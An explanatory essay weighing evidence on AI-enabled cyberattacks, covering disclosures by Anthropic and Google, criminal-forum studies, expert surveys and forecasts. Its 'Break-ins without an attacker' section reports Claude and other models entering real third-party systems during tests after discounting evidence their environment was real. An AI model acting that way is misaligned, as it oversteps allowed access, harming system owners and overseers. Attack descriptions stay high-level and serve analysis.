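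Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted much more detail. She asked which tasks AI had really sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling", how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had described the human approvals and the fabrications without saying how often either occurred. Her question about standard tools matters most because it concerns uplift, while Anthropic's percentage describes autonomy.

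Klein came closest to an answer when he estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but he did not say how he arrived at that number. If he is right, the uplift depends heavily on who the attacker is. A criminal working alone would gain far more than a large state, which can find ten more hackers without much trouble. But the criminal would first have to build the framework.

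Some critics doubted the Chinese connection. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. They may instead have chosen Claude because it was better at the job, as open-weight models were still months behind closed ones in 2025. Klein's evidence for the attribution included overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped at weekends. He said he had more evidence that he could not disclose.

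Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, as did Meta, which released its own open models.

### Stronger cases in 2026

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second login step but still required a valid password. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

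Google's evidence came from the exploit script, which had the textbook layout and long explanatory comments typical of a language model, as well as an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google argues, however, that models are well suited to noticing this kind of logic error, which older tools tend to miss.

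In November Google went further in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had found an exposed server hosting a system called exploit_agent. The system examined software updates to see which flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on machines that had not installed the updates, and could launch those attacks without a hacker directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims.

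This evidence is better than Anthropic's in one respect, because it includes the attacker's own software, not just one side's record of conversations with a model. But Google did not disclose how many attacks had succeeded. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, said that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

### What criminals tell each other

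None of these cases shows how common such attacks are. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied that question in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They picked out almost 98,000 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, analysed about 3,200 closely and read through some 20,000 more. They later added data up to July 2026.

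Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in AI but little technical disruption. People who could already program saved some time. Novices got little out of AI coding tools and did better with the ready-made scripts that had circulated for years. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which criminals had already automated heavily. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, but mostly for the sort of programming any business needs.

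Google said in November 2025 that the underground market for AI tools had "matured", but it was describing what sellers advertised. Hughes and colleagues looked for satisfied customers and found hardly any, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. The people behind one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions.

A criminal who used AI to find a valuable software flaw would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods normally lead to a trade in tools and tutorials, and that they found no such trade for AI-assisted hacking. That argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but the study leaves out states, serious organised crime and invitation-only groups, the attackers most capable of causing a catastrophe. The "prominent" criminals whom Google caught with the zero-day may well have been outside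 its scope too. The study's advice, "don't panic", therefore applies to the typical forum user and has little bearing on the worst case.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's data has almost the opposite bias. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and scored the account's risk based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

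The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw users shift from preparing attacks towards working inside networks, with less phishing and more attempts to list a victim's user accounts. The risk score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, so the rise doesn't show that attackers did more damage.

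Most of these users were still preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop hacking tools, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group the maximum score of 100 because of how it chained techniques together, though it used no more techniques than many medium-risk users. The campaign was real but far from typical, so it is easier to reconcile with the Cambridge findings.

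The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of attackers, or even of the accounts that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose them because each had enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily. The sample also leaves out anyone who avoided detection or used another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case each company sees only part of it.

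Case studies are even more selective. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Increasingly alarming case studies could reflect a growing threat, better detection or a larger pool of cases to choose from.

### Break-ins without an attacker

Some of the real break-ins of 2026 involved no malicious user. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their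 tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

These incidents are evidence of what AI models can do, and in one way better evidence than a cyber range provides, because nobody had built these systems to be attacked. They also show that a model can break into someone's network without anyone intending it to, a danger that counting malicious users would miss. Because testers set the tasks, the incidents are not evidence of what criminals or spies are doing with AI.

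## Experts who changed their view and experts who did not

The tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 gave experts plenty of reason to change their minds. Surveys do not reliably show whether they did, because the organisers mostly asked different people different questions each year. Individuals who published their views are easier to track, but they are a small and outspoken group.

### Surveys of security leaders

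The most direct survey question appears in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024* (2024), part of a yearly series that draws on executives, security chiefs, officials and academics. Between June and October 2023, the Forum asked 199 respondents whether generative AI would give attackers or defenders the overall advantage in the next two years. About 56% said attackers, 35% expected the balance to hold, and 9% said defenders. Most respondents were therefore pessimistic about the balance well before any model could carry out a serious attack.

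The Forum does not seem to have repeated the question, since the executive summaries and AI chapters of *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* and *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* give no result for it. The Forum did ask in all three editions which effect of generative AI on security worried people most.

| Edition | Survey dates | Respondents | Most worried about attackers' capabilities | Most worried about data leaks |
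|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | June–October 2023 | 199 | 46% | 20% |
| 2025 | September–October 2024 | 321 | 47% | 22% |
| 2026 | August–October 2025 | 804 | 29% | 34% |

The share of security leaders who named attackers as their top worry fell while evidence of the danger was growing, but this may not mean they felt safer. Respondents were choosing their top worry, so the share can fall simply because another worry grew. The much larger sample in 2025 may also have included different kinds of people. The last survey closed on 1 October 2025, two days before Anthropic announced its inflection point and six weeks before it described the espionage campaign, so its results don't capture reactions to either.

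The World Economic Forum reports that 66% of respondents in its 2025 edition expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than any other technology in the coming year, and 94% did in its 2026 edition. This comparison misleads in the opposite direction, exaggerating the increase, because people could evidently pick only one technology in the first survey but several in the second. The first survey's answers add up to about 100%, whereas in the second, 37% also named quantum technologies.

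### Panels and forecasts

A Delphi study asks experts for numerical estimates, lets them compare their reasons, and then asks them again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used this method to estimate how AI would change the losses from ransomware attacks on small businesses. The study was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Their answers can show what experts disagree about, but a group of nine volunteers doesn't represent the profession as a whole.

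Their model calculates expected losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage when it does. The experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI solved harder benchmark problems. Because the estimates are multiplied, modest disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about expected losses. Losses would rise by about 46% if AI raised each quantity by a tenth, but would be about five times as high if it raised each by half.

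The nine experts disagreed, especially about the number of attackers and the size of the damage, and their estimates of both diverged more as the benchmark problems got harder. One expert gave a figure one third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

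The study also modelled attacks on critical infrastructure, but the human panel did not work on those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Both groups gave estimates for only one scenario, small-business ransomware, and the imaginary experts predicted much smaller increases in risk than the real ones. The study therefore contains very little expert opinion on the scenarios closest to catastrophe.

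Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks the predictions of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, against actual results. Their median forecast was that the best score on Cybench, a set of competition hacking problems, would rise from 35% to 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. They underestimated this progress even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were close to the actual results. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

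None of these exercises followed the same experts' views on AI cyberattacks from 2023 to 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was designed to track opinion this way, but it started only in summer 2025. The first question its organisers repeated was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

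In May and June 2026, that panel did consider severe harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

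The 62% covers every kind of harm from AI over nearly 25 years, so it is not the chance of a cyber catastrophe. The death toll in the question is also close to California's threshold and far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's. The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, and 1% if it advances slowly. The experts expected ordinary cybercrime to grow either way, with yearly losses reported to the FBI rising from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow, or $70 billion if it is rapid.

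### People who changed their minds

Nicholas Carlini has documented his change of mind unusually well. He was a researcher at Google DeepMind in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, which sells the models whose abilities he describes. The blogger rob137 (2026) writes that Carlini was quietly sceptical of language models for years. When one learned to explain jokes, he thought it was cute and wanted to hear when it could do something useful. In an early 2025 essay, he wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind."

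Carlini's reversal was about whether language models were useful at all, and his warnings about hacking became more specific afterwards. In November 2025 he wrote in *Are large language models worth it?* that the models were already harming people and carried serious further risks (Carlini, 2025). In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he predicted that criminals would use malware that reads every file on a victim's computer and writes a blackmail letter about any secret it finds.

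By March 2026, he and his colleagues had used Claude to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, and had hundreds of other possible flaws they had not yet had time to check, according to *Black-hat LLMs*, Conference Intel's summary of his talk. His view of AI capability had changed most. Anthropic benefits when people believe Claude is this capable, but the programmers who maintain Linux can examine the flaws, so his claim requires less trust than Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign.

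Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had no such commercial interest. In January 2024 he complained in a blog post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, that convincing but worthless AI-written bug reports were wasting the project's time. In October 2025 he praised a batch of findings that the researcher Joshua Rogers had made with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. Yet in January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying for reported flaws because bad reports kept coming. These positions are consistent, because AI had become valuable to a skilled researcher who checked its output, while people who didn't check it were still sending worthless reports. Stenberg had changed his mind about capability, but his experience suggests that uplift still depended heavily on the user.

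The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, places the turn slightly later. ISRG (2026) says AI became essential for vulnerability research in early 2026. It recalls that an AI-written report sent to a project in 2025 was probably "slop", whereas a year later such a report probably described a real bug, though it might well misjudge the bug's severity. Because this is a recollection, it is weaker evidence of a change of mind than Stenberg's dated posts. If ISRG has the timing right, though, Anthropic announced an inflection point some months before many software maintainers could see one in the reports they received.

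Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, is better described as an early believer in AI than as someone who changed his view. In March 2026 he argued that AI agents were about to transform the economics of finding and exploiting flaws, but he had already criticised AI sceptics in a June 2025 essay about programming.

### People who held firm

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, judges the threat by what attackers adopt rather than by what a model can do in a test. In November 2025 he and Kevin Beaumont ridiculed a working paper from MIT's business school and a security company that attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. MIT took the paper down. Hutchins and Beaumont were right to object, because ransomware gangs were doing very well with stolen passwords and known flaws and had little reason to replace methods that worked.

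Adoption is good evidence for the use claim, but it lags behind capability, sometimes by a lot. A gang may ignore a better tool until its old one stops making money or a rival starts making more. The exploit_agent server that Google found in 2026 suggests that some attackers had begun to switch, but it does not show that Hutchins and Beaumont were wrong about 2025.

Yann LeCun's objection is about Anthropic's motives. When Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, he accused it of seeking regulation, and in April 2026 he also dismissed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Suspicion of a company's motives is a good reason to want outside tests. AISI had carried out some on Mythos Preview, and a regulatory motive at Anthropic cannot explain the results. Some members of the forecasting panel, by contrast, took Anthropic's decision not to make the model generally available as evidence that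 AI had crossed a dangerous threshold.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, took a middle position before Mythos and largely kept it. In October 2025, he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned that AI was improving at every phase of an attack faster than most people had expected, but argued that defenders could use the same abilities to find and fix flaws continuously. In April 2026, he and Barath Raghavan described Mythos as a real but incremental step. They doubted it would give attackers a permanent advantage everywhere. They distinguished systems that owners can patch quickly, such as browsers and cloud services, from industrial equipment and household devices that owners rarely update.

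Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), also emphasised that defenders have the same tools as attackers. They argued that automated methods of finding flaws have so far tended to help defenders, because developers can run them on their own code first. This argument never depended on the models being weak, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of the claim that models have become better at hacking and still reject the claim that AI cyberattacks are a catastrophic risk.

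### From capability to catastrophe

Scholars have debated for decades whether computer networks favour attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects the arguments on each side and examines how AI would affect each one at five levels of progress, from current systems to AI that overcomes what now seem to be hard limits. Studying the direction of change is sensible because AI could help attackers more than defenders and still leave defenders ahead, or the reverse.

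AI models that are better at hacking could lead to catastrophe through a deliberate attack only if attack skills spread, defenders patch too slowly, critical systems are exposed, and somebody intends mass harm.

Skills spread partly through access to AI models, which open-weight models have tended to provide several months after the best closed ones. The best objection is that having a model doesn't mean being able to use it. The people who sent Stenberg worthless bug reports had access to AI, as did the forum users in the Cambridge study, whose results were disappointing. This objection was strong in 2025, but it weakens as models become more autonomous, because a model that can run a whole attack requires less skill from the person who starts it.

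Slow patching has the most evidence behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many organisations struggle with basic security, and warns of "flash attacks" that are over before a person can respond. Attackers can also use AI to turn a security update into an exploit, as exploit_agent did. ISRG adds that this works even when the program's source code is secret.

However, a program contains a finite number of flaws, and its developers can look for them before attackers do. ISRG guesses that well-resourced projects might remove as many as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. This is a bold guess because nobody knows how many flaws a program started with. Many defenders are also already using AI. In the 2026 edition of the World Economic Forum's report, 77% of organisations had adopted it for cybersecurity, mostly to detect phishing and intrusions.

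But ISRG also expects the vast majority of projects without the means or motivation for thorough AI audits to become extremely vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks.

Several institutions now expect AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies predict that attackers will benefit first, but that the balance could shift towards defenders if governments and companies invest and work together. In May 2026 Akshay Joshi, who heads the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre, also said that AI could shift the balance towards defenders. Scoop's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* quotes him and reports that organisations making extensive use of AI in security cut the average cost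 of a breach by up to $1.9 million. Those organisations were probably richer and better run to begin with, so AI may account for only part of the saving. A long-run advantage for defenders would also not help a hospital that is attacked in the meantime.

Attackers have reached some critical systems. In April 2025, hackers opened a floodgate at a Norwegian hydropower dam, releasing 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. The case supports both sides. The hackers could operate the machinery, but causing mass casualties would usually also require safety systems, manual controls and emergency services to fail.

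Very large economic losses seem easier to cause, because so many organisations depend on the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world and caused an estimated $5 billion in losses, according to the World Economic Forum's 2025 edition. That was an accident, and CrowdStrike helped its customers recover, whereas an attacker who got into a similarly widespread product would try to make recovery harder. The $5 billion loss is five times California's threshold for a catastrophe but only a few per cent of OpenAI's, so an attack would have to be dozens of times worse to meet OpenAI's definition.

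The premise about intent has the least evidence. Criminals generally want their victims alive and able to pay, and states have to consider retaliation. People who do want mass casualties have mostly lacked the skills for a major cyberattack. AI matters mainly because it might give those skills to people who already have the intent, so this premise depends on the first one. The world is much safer in this respect if only capable states can use the best models than if anybody can.

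An attacker can cause enormous damage without intending all of it. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including a Danish shipping company that the attackers had little to gain from crippling. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion. An AI system that chooses its own route through connected networks could get out of control in the same way, so a reckless attacker could cause a catastrophe without intending one.
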